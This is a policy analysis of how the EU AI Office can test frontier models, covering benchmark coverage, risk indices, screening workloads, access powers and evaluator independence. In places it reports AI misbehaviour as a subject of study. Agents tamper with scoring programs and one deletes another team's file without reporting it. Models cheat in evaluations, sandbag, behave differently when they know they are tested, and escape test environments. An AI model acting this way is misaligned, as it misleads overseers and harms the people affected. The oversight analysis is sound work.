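Who sits on the committee also matters. The Commission told a complainant that participants in JTC 21, the joint committee that writes the AI standards, receive the minutes, but that it can't share them widely with the public because of data protection and copyright. That reply led the European Ombudsman to question the Commission about how transparent the process is. A threshold for acceptable risk should be set only by a committee whose minutes the public can read, though closed minutes might be tolerable for a standard on record-keeping.

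### The case for giving every model the same tests

If ten providers each design 30 tests of their own, the AI Office has to understand 300 designs before it can interpret the results. If all ten use the same 30 tests, it has to understand only 30. Common tests also stop a provider from picking the test on which its model looks safest, and let outsiders follow progress from one year to the next.

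These benefits are large for a small office. Regulators still need to ask whether common tests would measure the right things, whether companies or models would game them, and whether the tests would last long enough to justify the effort.

### Poor coverage

The best-known evidence on coverage is from August 2025. *Bench-2-CoP* examined five benchmarks chosen from those used by five large developers, plus a newer and harder one called Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions according to which of the Code's 13 capabilities and 9 propensities each one tested. The researchers then tried three AI models as labellers and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts, to label the whole collection. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and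 0.82 for propensities.

| Capability or propensity in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to invent facts | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
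| Automating AI research | 0 |

The researchers also averaged across benchmarks so that the largest wouldn't dominate. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned invented facts and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, with some questions counting towards both.

Some of the totals are less meaningful than they look. More than half of the questions come from MMLU, a set of exam questions. Nearly 100,000 of the 115,700 MMLU questions appear to be practice material supplied with the benchmark, and the test itself has about 14,000. The study also finds that 88.2% of all questions are relevant to harmful manipulation, but only because it counts invented facts and bias as components of that risk. The questions that test manipulation directly number 642, a third of one per cent of all the questions.

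The choice of benchmarks matters even more. The researchers left out coding tests because they saw little direct relevance to safety. They also left out SecureBio's biology test, although their own survey showed that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. The zeros are therefore good evidence that popular general-purpose benchmarks can't serve as systemic-risk tests, but not that nobody was testing for these risks. Counting questions is also a crude measure, because one 32-step attack on a simulated network reveals more about offensive cyber skills than a thousand multiple-choice questions.

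Researchers have since filled some of the gaps. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests for self-replication, deception, and agents that develop in unwanted ways as they expand their own memory and tools. In the deception tests, contaminating as little as 1% to 5% of the data made models dishonest in unrelated areas. Two public rankings from autumn 2026, described below, also include loss of control. The objection about coverage is therefore weaker than it was in August 2025, but it still applies to a provider that fills a Model Report with scores from famous benchmarks. The Office could reject such a report by asking which capability in the Code each score measures.

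### What a letter grade can bear

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* presents EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index, the most direct attempt so far to compare providers on the Code's four specified risks. In September 2026, the index covered 18 models and used 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Its developers linked each benchmark to particular harms, and each harm to one of the four risks.

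The index tests each item in its original form, then in altered forms that should preserve the harm. Some versions reword the request, make it more or less formal or frame it differently. In another, the tester asks the model to reconsider its answer. In the last, a separate AI model writes a realistic setting around the request, with a task for the tested model, background documents and some pressure to finish. Answers to the original wording don't count towards the grade, because a model may have seen that wording in training.

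The dashboard can show a model's average score across all the altered versions, or a worst-case score that counts only its lowest result on each item. The worst-case score is between 14 and 37 points lower, depending on the model. The published scores fit fifteen equal bands from F- to A+, each about 6.7 points wide. On those bands, Claude Sonnet 5 falls from an A to a B in the worst case, and Mistral Small 4 from a C- to an F+.

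The worst case across versions of a test item is the better guide to what a persistent attacker could get, but it depends on how many versions the testers try. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time whatever the wording. With five independent versions of an item, at least one answer will be harmful 41% of the time, and with ten versions 65%. A second index could give the same model a much worse grade by adding versions, so a common format would have to specify the number of versions.

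Users can also choose how much a model's capability should count. If *s* is the safety score, *c* a separate capability score and *w* the weight, all but the weight on a scale of 0 to 100, the result is:

*s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

A careful, capable model might have a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60, and a careless, weak one might have 60 and 20. At *w* = 0 they get 80 and 60, so the careful model ranks higher. At *w* = 0.5 they get about 57 and 69, and the order reverses. Both orders are defensible, since a capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, but the data don't determine the right weight. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* states this and lets readers change the weight with a slider. A regulator who quotes one of its grades should also quote the settings.

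The grades are good enough to show large differences in how models respond to the same requests, but too coarse to show small ones. The grades for manipulation are the least reliable. A human judge compared 96 altered items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, but for manipulation only two thirds did. Two AI models did much of the scoring, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and these companies' own models came first and second. The AI judges agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but the human check covered fewer than 100 responses. Repeating the scoring with a judge from another company would be worthwhile.

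Readers may also trust the grades too much. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it doesn't represent. An office that published letter grades would probably have the same problem, and politicians and customers might read a B+ as a certificate. The index's developers say it doesn't certify anyone as safe or compliant.

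### A ranking of agents that cheat

The other ranking, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, comes from Gray Swan, a private company that tests AI models for safety. Its researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them and publish the results. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

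The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and testers run each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Among Google's models, the rate was 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An office should compare models rather than companies, because a single grade for Google would hide most of this variation.

The final figure averages 25 scenarios, so one scenario in which a model always cheats adds four percentage points. The gap between Astra and Neon could come from just two scenarios, which may or may not resemble anything customers do. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too wide to come from two scenarios.

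Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. EuroSafeAI publishes its code and data, so anyone can check its work, but developers can also train on the data. Neither choice is clearly better. A public institute could get some of the benefits of both by keeping its current items private and publishing them after replacing them.

It also matters that a company, Gray Swan, runs the tracker. Gray Swan has an independence policy, but its December changelog credits Meta on the cheating benchmark and includes results for an Nvidia model labelled with the name of Gray Swan's own technology, Cygnet. There may be nothing wrong with either, but an office that relied on the tracker would need to know what Meta contributed and whether Gray Swan tests its own products the same way it tests others'.

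### Gaming

In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and pollute less during it. The test was public and always the same, so this was fairly easy. AI developers could do something similar, deliberately or by accident, by training a model on a known benchmark.

In EuroSafeAI's tests, rewording the questions changed no model's score by more than 3.5 points, so the models probably hadn't just memorised the published versions. The realistic settings had a much larger effect. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash scored 81 on the original questions and 64 in the realistic settings, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80 and 88. A regulator that had used the original questions as the standard test would have rated the two models about equal.

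Models can also game a test themselves. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the task or its surroundings. In a fixed benchmark, such a flaw can inflate scores for years, so the common protocol should require testers to read the records of successful attempts as well as failed ones.

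A debate between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows how gaming changes once a measure has consequences. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed *perplexity* as a shared measure of how intelligent models are. A language model starts its training by learning to predict the next word fragment in a text. To measure perplexity, testers give the model a text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each fragment that actually came next. The *loss* is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, and a lower value is better. A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely fragments.

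OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. The same article puts OpenAI's loss at about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits a week after Pachocki, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

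Loss has one clear advantage over the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, because it reflects the gains developers keep making in training better models with the same amount of computing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR's staff who makes roughly this point. Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

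His first objection is that loss does not measure anything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives another example from the same post, in which GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 against 149). Although the index is Anthropic's own, few people would dispute that o1 was more capable than GPT-4o.

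Kaplan also argues that companies can change the measured loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. This is a bigger problem for a limit than for a research tool. A company comparing its own models wants an accurate loss, while a company approaching a limit would like its model to look worse than it is, which is easy to arrange. Even honest companies' losses may not be comparable, because their models can split the same text into different numbers of fragments. If one model splits a file into 1,000 fragments with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 800 with an average loss of 1.10, the total losses are 900 and 880. The second model predicts the file slightly better, although its loss per fragment is higher. OpenAI and Anthropic also each measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not the loss values.

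A regulator could fix part of this by giving every company the same hidden text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. That wouldn't answer Kaplan's remaining objection, that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. He would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. To cheat, a company would then have to hold back on several measures at once, though the regulator would also have more to check.

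Kaplan's case against a limit based on loss alone seems convincing, but loss can still be useful to the AI Office. If a company's new model has a much lower loss than its last one, and its Model Report shows no change in dangerous capabilities, the Office has a good reason to ask how hard the testers tried.

### Obsolescence

Benchmarks now go out of date faster than standards committees can replace them. For instance, success rates on AISI's Zero Energy network no longer distinguish between the best models. A European standard that had named that network as the test for cyber offence would already need revising.

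A benchmark that the best models always pass can still be useful for assessing less capable ones. If a smaller provider's new model beats Zero Energy, the Office learns that the model has reached the level of GPT-6 Astra and can ask whether its safeguards are comparable. It makes sense to keep old tests for this purpose and add harder ones for the best models.

New tests make it harder to follow progress over time, because a lower score may only mean that the tasks are harder. The usual solution is to run an old model on the new test. If last year's model scored 60% on the old tasks and 45% on the new ones, the new set is 15 points harder for that model. Companies withdraw old models, so at least one reference model should be available for anybody to download and keep.

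All this favours keeping the protocol fixed while replacing the tasks. The Office would lose the convenience of a permanent benchmark, but the scores would stay meaningful for longer.

### When several teams run the same test

A protocol makes results comparable only if different teams get similar results when they follow it. Governments have been testing whether they do since November 2024, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (now NAAIMES) ran its first joint exercise. Members tested the same model, documented and compared their methods, and discussed how the differences had affected the results. They also ran the tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how testing tools could work together better.

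The third exercise, which appears to be the latest, tested AI agents. The network's report, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (NAAIMES, 2025), lists the exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The UK, Singapore and Japan led the work, and AISI names the European Commission among the participants. The exercise aimed to improve testing methods, so it is more useful as a guide to running tests than as evidence about how safe agents are.

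One part of the work shows that a shared test still leaves many choices open. Two agents received tasks in eight languages, and two AI judges and human annotators assessed the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. They recorded separately whether the agent completed a harmful task or did only part of it. Suppose an agent completes 12 of 100 fraudulent tasks, does part of another 18 and refuses the rest. Two teams running the same test on this agent would report different rates, 12% if they count only completed tasks and 30% if they also count partial ones.

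The network has since tried to agree on such choices. A meeting between members and industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025 produced a preliminary consensus on automated testing, according to NIST (2026), the American standards agency. The July 2026 best-practice document then set out steps for running a test, tracking the results and finding bugs. That document is probably the best starting point for a common protocol in the EU, since the Commission already takes part in the network and the institutes can revise it much faster than CEN and CENELEC can revise a standard.

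Before standardising a protocol, the AI Office should have at least two teams follow it separately on the same model. The gap between their results shows how large a difference between two providers' results must be to be meaningful. If the teams get 15% and 27% for Heron, a 10-point difference between Heron and Kestrel is no reason to treat their providers differently.

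## How a small office chooses what to check, and the access it can demand

Having two separate teams run the same test takes more staff, and the AI Office has few. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July 2026, days before the Office's powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The two units that enforce the Act, one for regulation and compliance and one for the safety of advanced models, together had 71, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The European Commission says the whole Office has more than 125 staff, but some of its six units, such as those for robotics and innovation, do other work.

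| Team or proposal | People | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that evaluates models | 36 | July 2026 |
| Safety and compliance units together | 71 | July 2026 |
| Extra contract posts for those two units | About 40 | During 2027 |
| Axel Voss's minimum for the two units | 200 | Proposed in December 2024 |
| Pour Demain's minimum for supervising general-purpose models | 160 | By 2030 |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | About 250, of whom about 90 technical | August 2025 |

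The British figures and the demand from Voss, a member of the European Parliament, come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Christoph cites the target from Pour Demain, a think tank. AISI has no law to enforce, so its staff can spend their time on research and testing. The Office is further behind than the totals suggest because its staff also have to write formal decisions and answer providers' lawyers.

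The extra posts will help, though some are for lawyers and paralegals. European Commission (2026) expects the openings during 2027. If the Office fills all of them and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people, well short of either target. Other published numbers are hard to reconcile with these. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports the Office gaining 38 people at the end of July, which may be the existing unit described as a new one. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes an earlier plan for 53 more.

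Hiring is also a problem. According to Transformer, the Office can hire only EU citizens, recruitment takes months, and its advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn millions. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published about twenty months later, mentions the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, has said that some models have become so powerful that they are increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing needs highly qualified people and enough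 time (InternetUA, *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту*, 2026).

### Buying in tests

The Office also pays outsiders to test models. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a tender notice for technical assistance, divides the work into six lots. Four match the Code's specified risks, one covers "sociotechnical" risks, and the last covers the software and cloud computing needed to test agents. For each risk, contractors develop scenarios and thresholds with the Office, build new tests that only the Commission can see, and carry out red-teaming or uplift studies on demand. The private tests are probably the most valuable, because a provider can't train a model on questions it has never seen.

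The non-profit FAR.AI leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, whose cyberattack risk models appeared earlier.

The six lots together are worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, while AISI started with £100 million. The average lot is about €1.5 million, which doesn't buy many large experiments. Participants in the biology trial in Massachusetts spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. At €25 an hour, their time alone would cost more than €550,000, over a third of an average lot, excluding the cost of the laboratory.

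Contractors can run the tests, but the Office still has to decide which models are worth testing.

### Cheap tests first

A regulator can screen every model quickly and run an expensive evaluation only on those that the screen flags, much as hospitals sort patients on arrival because they can't give everyone a scan.

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a two-tier scheme of this kind. In the first tier, every general-purpose model takes a set of inexpensive capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, such as simulated chats with users. A model that scores below a minimum and shows no warning signs normally needs no further testing. Models above the minimum then take safety tests for particular risks, such as cyber offence or help with weapons. So do models meant for sensitive uses like medical diagnosis,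 whatever their score. A group of experts from several fields would set the minimum, and Vanschoren suggests updating the tests about every six months.

The study also proposes a combined trigger for classifying a model as one with systemic risk, based on high general capabilities and harmful tendencies shown in safety tests. Vanschoren reasons that a very capable model isn't necessarily dangerous, while a model behind the frontier may still help with a cyberattack.

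This external study is not Commission policy. The Joint Research Centre published it, and its editors state that the recommendations are the author's opinion. Vanschoren designed the scheme to decide which models to regulate, whereas the Office mostly has to decide which updates to regulated models it should examine. The two-stage order also works for updates. The combined trigger needs a small change, because an update can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. For updates, either a jump in capability or a drop in safety should be enough to trigger an examination. If a new version of Heron is no better at hacking but refuses half as often, the Office should want to look at it.

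The first tier has a gap, though, because it checks directly for manipulation and loss of control but leaves weapons and cyber offence until the second. A model with mediocre general scores and an unusual talent for hacking could drop out before anyone tested that talent, which is the case Vanschoren warns about. Adding a few dozen biology questions and hacking tasks to the screen would take few resources and close most of the gap.

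The trigger also has to be selective. According to Vanschoren, many models fail more than 10% of the time on the AI Luminate benchmark, which measures how well models resist dangerous requests. Flagging every model above that rate would save the Office little work.

### Twenty updates and one team

Suppose providers release 20 model updates in a year, and 4 of them actually cross a risk tier. A full evaluation takes a testing team 30 working days, so evaluating all 20 would take one team 600 days. A team has about 220 working days a year, so the Office would need nearly three teams that did nothing else.

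Instead, the Office screens all 20. The screen catches 90% of the updates that cross a tier and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

| | Updates | Flagged, on average | Not flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a tier | 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Don't cross a tier | 16 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| **Total** | **20** | **6.8** | **13.2** |

One team can just about manage the 204 days it takes to evaluate the 6.8 flagged updates, but screening adds two days per update, which raises the total to 244 days. The number of flags will also vary from year to year. If the screen's errors are independent, it will flag eight or more updates in about one year out of three, so the Office needs a contractor on call or a rule for who waits.

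The drawback is that the screen misses an average of 0.4 dangerous updates a year. The chance of missing at least one is 34% in a single year and 72% over three years.

This is a large improvement for an office that would otherwise pick seven updates at random, which would miss 2.6 of the 4 on average. The provider also still has to assess any model the Office misses. But if the provider's tests and the Office's screen both use short hacking tasks, a model that is dangerous only in long attacks could pass both.

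The answer should also depend on the risk. Suppose the Office makes the screen more sensitive, so that it catches 98% of the dangerous updates but wrongly flags half of the rest. It now flags 11.9 updates, the evaluations take 358 days, and the average number of misses falls from 0.4 to 0.08. The Office spends 154 extra days to avoid 0.32 misses, which is about 480 days, or more than two years of one team's work, for each miss avoided. That seems clearly worth it for a model that might help someone start an epidemic. The case is weaker for cyber offence, because attacks leave traces, the Office may learn of its mistake within weeks, and the provider can then tighten its filters. The Office could therefore use the sensitive screen for biology and the ordinary one for cyber offence.

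A harder problem is that the Office won't know whether the screen catches 90% of dangerous models. To estimate this, testers would run the screen on older models that full evaluations have already found to be above a tier. If the screen flagged all 10 of 10 such models, it could still be missing up to 26% of dangerous ones, by the same arithmetic as for failed break-in attempts. The screen would have to flag all 29 of 29 models before the Office could say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%, and that many suitable models probably don't exist. For the first few years, any figure for the screen's accuracy will be partly a guess.

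Random checks are unlikely to catch what the screen misses. If the Office also evaluates two of the 13 or so unflagged updates each year, it spends 60 days and has about a 6% chance of finding one that the screen should have flagged. The better argument for random checks is that providers can't count on an unflagged update going unchecked. The Office should also run a full evaluation after some events, whatever the screen shows, such as a serious incident with the model or a Model Report whose figures don't match the Office's own quick tests.

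### Updates that count as "similarly safe or safer"

The Code also has providers do a kind of triage. Under Appendix 2, a provider can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if the model compares well with a reference model. The reference is normally a model whose risks the provider has fully assessed and found acceptable, and which it knows enough about to make the comparison.

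The new model qualifies only if the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario and knows of no change in the model's design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk. The model must also score no higher than the reference on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. A model that qualifies doesn't need an independent external evaluation for that risk, and the provider can skip the six-monthly update of its Model Report.

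This makes sense for the many updates that make a model cheaper or faster. Without a rule like this, a provider might spend a month retesting a smaller copy of a model it had already tested thoroughly, and the Office would have to read the results.

Small increases can add up unnoticed. Suppose Heron scores 50 out of 100 on a short hacking benchmark, with a margin of error of two points, and each of the next five updates scores one point more than the last. If the company only compares each update with the version before it, all five look similarly safe. But the fifth scores five points higher than the original Heron, and the third was already outside the margin. Guidance should require providers to compare each update with the last fully evaluated version and report the total increase since then.

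Lightweight benchmarks are also the easiest tests for models to recognise and the fastest to go out of date. If Heron and its successor both score 100 on an old benchmark, the successor has scored "no higher", but the provider has learned nothing about whether the successor is more dangerous. A provider should have to choose a benchmark on which the reference model still fails a fair share of the tasks.

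The Office would do well to focus its own screening on updates that providers claim are similarly safe to a reference model, because outsiders are least likely to have tested these. It could ask each provider for a list of them, with the reference model and both models' scores, which would take the provider an hour to compile.

### From a conversation to the Office's own tests

Resolving a flagged update need not take 30 days. Suppose the screen flags an update to Heron because it solves twice as many hacking tasks as before. The Office can begin with a technical dialogue and ask whether the company saw the same increase. The company may reply that it did, that it has already treated the update as upper-tier, and that the new safeguards are in place. If it supplies supporting records, the Office may need only a day or two to check them.

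If the reply is vague, the Office can make a formal request under Article 91. The questions may be the same, but the company now risks a fine for incorrect or misleading answers. Christoph suggested sending such requests to all the Code's signatories at the outset, to establish a routine and find gaps before they became accepted practice. The Commission instead wrote only to some developers. That saved its small staff a lot of reading, but the Office now has no common set of answers to compare with the next provider's.

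The last step is for the Office to evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for this. The Office can check compliance when the information it requested is insufficient, or investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel. That wording suggests that the Office can investigate a risk without an alert and without first finding the requested information insufficient. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board before it starts.

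The structured dialogue before a request for access is optional, so a regulator in a hurry could skip it. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

The first serious use of these steps came after models attacked real organisations during tests. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. So far the Commission has relied on requests for information. An evaluation could show how a model behaves in a badly isolated test, but it couldn't easily establish who left the connection open in January. Documents may therefore be more useful for much of this case.

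### What the Commission can ask to see

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider could have spent a year in court arguing over what that phrase includes. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 settles much of the argument with a list:

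| Type of access | What it could let testers do with Heron |
|---|---|
| API | Send requests and read the answers, roughly as a customer would |
| Source code | Check how the filters and other software around the model work |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Remove Heron's refusals with further training, or study its internal computations |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check that customers receive the version that the company tested |
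| System state | Pause Heron during a break-in, change what it sees, and let it continue |
| Employee-level access | Use internal versions and the company's own testing tools |

The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't demand the weights merely because they are on the list. But the provider must not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the work. The decision that requests access can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Without them, a provider could comply with a request for access but allow only ten queries a minute, making it impossible to finish a 100-million-token attack by the deadline.

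Access beyond the API matters most when a model may be hiding abilities. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) gives the example of METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 in 2025. METR said its setup was "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance by the model) and that it had limited access to information needed to interpret the results. Employee-level access would have helped METR interpret the results. It might also have helped METR detect sandbagging, though nobody yet has a reliable way to find hidden abilities in a model's weights.

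The Commission can also require a provider to switch off any logging that could record the tests. If Heron's company could read the Office's questions, it could train the next version on them, and the private tests the Office had paid for would be worthless. A company that knew when its model was being evaluated could also adjust the model's behaviour during the evaluation.

The incidents of 2026 show why switching off logs is risky. When a model escapes a test environment, the provider's records may be the only way to find out what it did. The Office can require a provider to stop logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, and it would be wise to start keeping complete logs of its own before it asks. It should also agree on an emergency contact with the provider, which won't notice that a test has gone wrong if it can't see the tests.

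A team of 36 will often need outside experts for such work. The regulation gives the Commission three ways to find them. It can publish a call for applications and keep a standing list of experts, whom it can later appoint without a new selection. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Or it can use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. The standing list looks most useful for a small office, because selecting experts after a model has been flagged could take longer than the evaluation.

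The Commission must consider an expert's ties to providers, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and check that the expert has adequate information security. It can end an appointment if the expert's independence or security turns out to be inadequate.

### Secrets, cost and the comments on the draft

Providers have good reason to worry about handing over weights. A thief who copied Heron's weights could remove the model's refusals and run it outside the company's monitoring. Each additional place that stores a copy is another target. The regulation binds experts to confidentiality and lets the provider object to a particular expert if it gives reasons. It also protects business secrets once formal proceedings begin. The best protection is probably to leave the weights on the provider's own machines, where testers can still have the access the regulation provides for.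 A small office in Brussels has no obvious reason to want to guard a copy itself.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. The computing for a few hundred long hacking runs is cheap. Staff time would cost more, because engineers have to set up the access, explain the internal tools and fix what breaks. Five engineers working on this for six weeks would spend 150 person-days, as much as a five-person team would spend on one of the evaluations in the example above. That would be a burden for a small provider. The regulation lets providers ask for a longer deadline but has no rule on who pays for the computing.

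The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, argued from the other side. In the comments that Uuk wrote for it in April 2026, it welcomed the list of access types, the power over logging and the interim measures. It also made seven recommendations. The final text, adopted in July, meets some of them:

| What the institute wanted | What the final regulation contains |
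|---|---|
| Experts declare their interests, and the declarations are public | A compulsory declaration, with no duty in the regulation to publish it |
| Experts can't join a provider for 12 months afterwards | No such rule |
| Access to versions with and without safeguards | No explicit mention, but employee-level access probably covers both |
| Longer evaluations for models with systemic risk | A deadline that the Commission sets case by case |
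| Published summaries of the findings | No duty to publish |
| Civil society can submit evidence during proceedings | No formal mechanism |
| Interim measures at any stage, including for models already on sale | Interim measures before proceedings open |

The declaration of interests is the clearest improvement, since the institute had complained that the draft required none. The lack of a rule on later jobs for the experts who evaluate the model is harder to defend, because the regulation has one for the outside lawyers and experts whom a provider hires to read the Commission's file. Those lawyers and experts must tell the Commission if they take a job with that provider within three years.

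The gap in interim measures, the Commission's temporary orders for urgent cases, could matter in practice. Suppose the Commission opens proceedings against Heron's company in March over a thin Model Report and learns in May that the model can shut down hospitals without help. The regulation's power to order interim measures applies "before opening proceedings", so the Commission would have to rely on its general power under Article 93 to restrict the model. That power may well be enough, but the Commission would be finding out during an emergency. The institute's other worry seems less serious, because the regulation mentions preventing a model "from being made available on the market" only as an example, which leaves room for orders about models already on sale.

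The lack of a duty to publish findings also weakens the Office. If it shows publicly that its evaluations find real faults, providers will take the next screen more seriously, and each of its few evaluations can have more effect. The regulation does not prevent it from publishing a summary that leaves out confidential information.

### Hungary's proposal for teams inside companies

All these powers begin with a request from outside the company. In October 2026, Hungary circulated an informal discussion paper that would instead put EU experts inside the process. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that it proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST), whose members could take part while a company was developing and testing a model, assess risks, and if necessary slow or stop development of models they judged too risky. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted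 the idea again in Brussels on 1 December. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for outside experts in development and testing, but argued that voluntary commitments by companies aren't enough.

The advantage of a resident team is that it could see a worrying result months before a model goes on sale and ask for another test that afternoon, whereas the Office may not receive a Model Report until the day of the sale. The team could also see what reports leave out, such as which tests a company abandoned, and models that the company shelved before launch but kept using internally.

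The authority to stop development is the difficult part, because the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and the Commission's existing measures mostly concern whether and how a model is available in the EU. A power to halt training would therefore probably need new legislation. Most of the relevant companies are also in the United States or China, where EU officials have no right to enter their offices. The EU could make resident teams a condition of selling in its market, but a company might then delay its European launch, and the EU would have no say over training that continued elsewhere. This may be why Tanács also calls for an international agreement.

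Even a weaker version, without the power to stop anything, would be hard to staff. Teams of four at five companies would take 20 people, more than half of the unit that evaluates models. The other 16 would have to supervise every remaining provider and check whether the resident teams were growing too friendly with the companies. Martino Lena, who mentions the Hungarian plan, also argues that access isn't enough, because providers still largely decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. Without an independent standard, a resident who could see every test would mostly learn how the company applies its own standard.

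A trial would be cheaper than a permanent corps. The Office could ask one willing provider to host two people from the start of final testing until the Model Report, then compare what they saw with the report. Small differences would let the Office rely more on reports and send its people elsewhere, while large ones would give it a much stronger case for more staff.

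## What makes an outside evaluator qualified and independent

Under Hungary's proposal, the EU would choose the experts who work inside AI companies. Today the companies choose them, and under the Code each provider also picks the outside evaluators who test its model before launch. The AI Office can rely on these tests only if the evaluators know how to run them, can see enough of the model and the company, and can report a bad result without suffering for it.

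### Competence, access and independence

The Code, as quoted by Zacherl, defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. The provider must also have no other control over the evaluator's conclusions, and contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should help ensure this.

An evaluator is *financially* independent if it could keep operating without the provider's money. The Code allows an evaluator to be paid by the provider but not to depend on it, so someone has to decide how much money is too much. EU audit law offers a benchmark. An audit firm that earns more than 15% of its fees from one bank, insurer or listed company for three consecutive years must discuss the threat to its independence with that client's audit committee. A testing firm that earned all its fees equally from five frontier developers would get 20% from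 each, and it would need seven such clients to get below 15%. Few companies build these models, so almost any firm that relied on their fees would exceed a similar limit.

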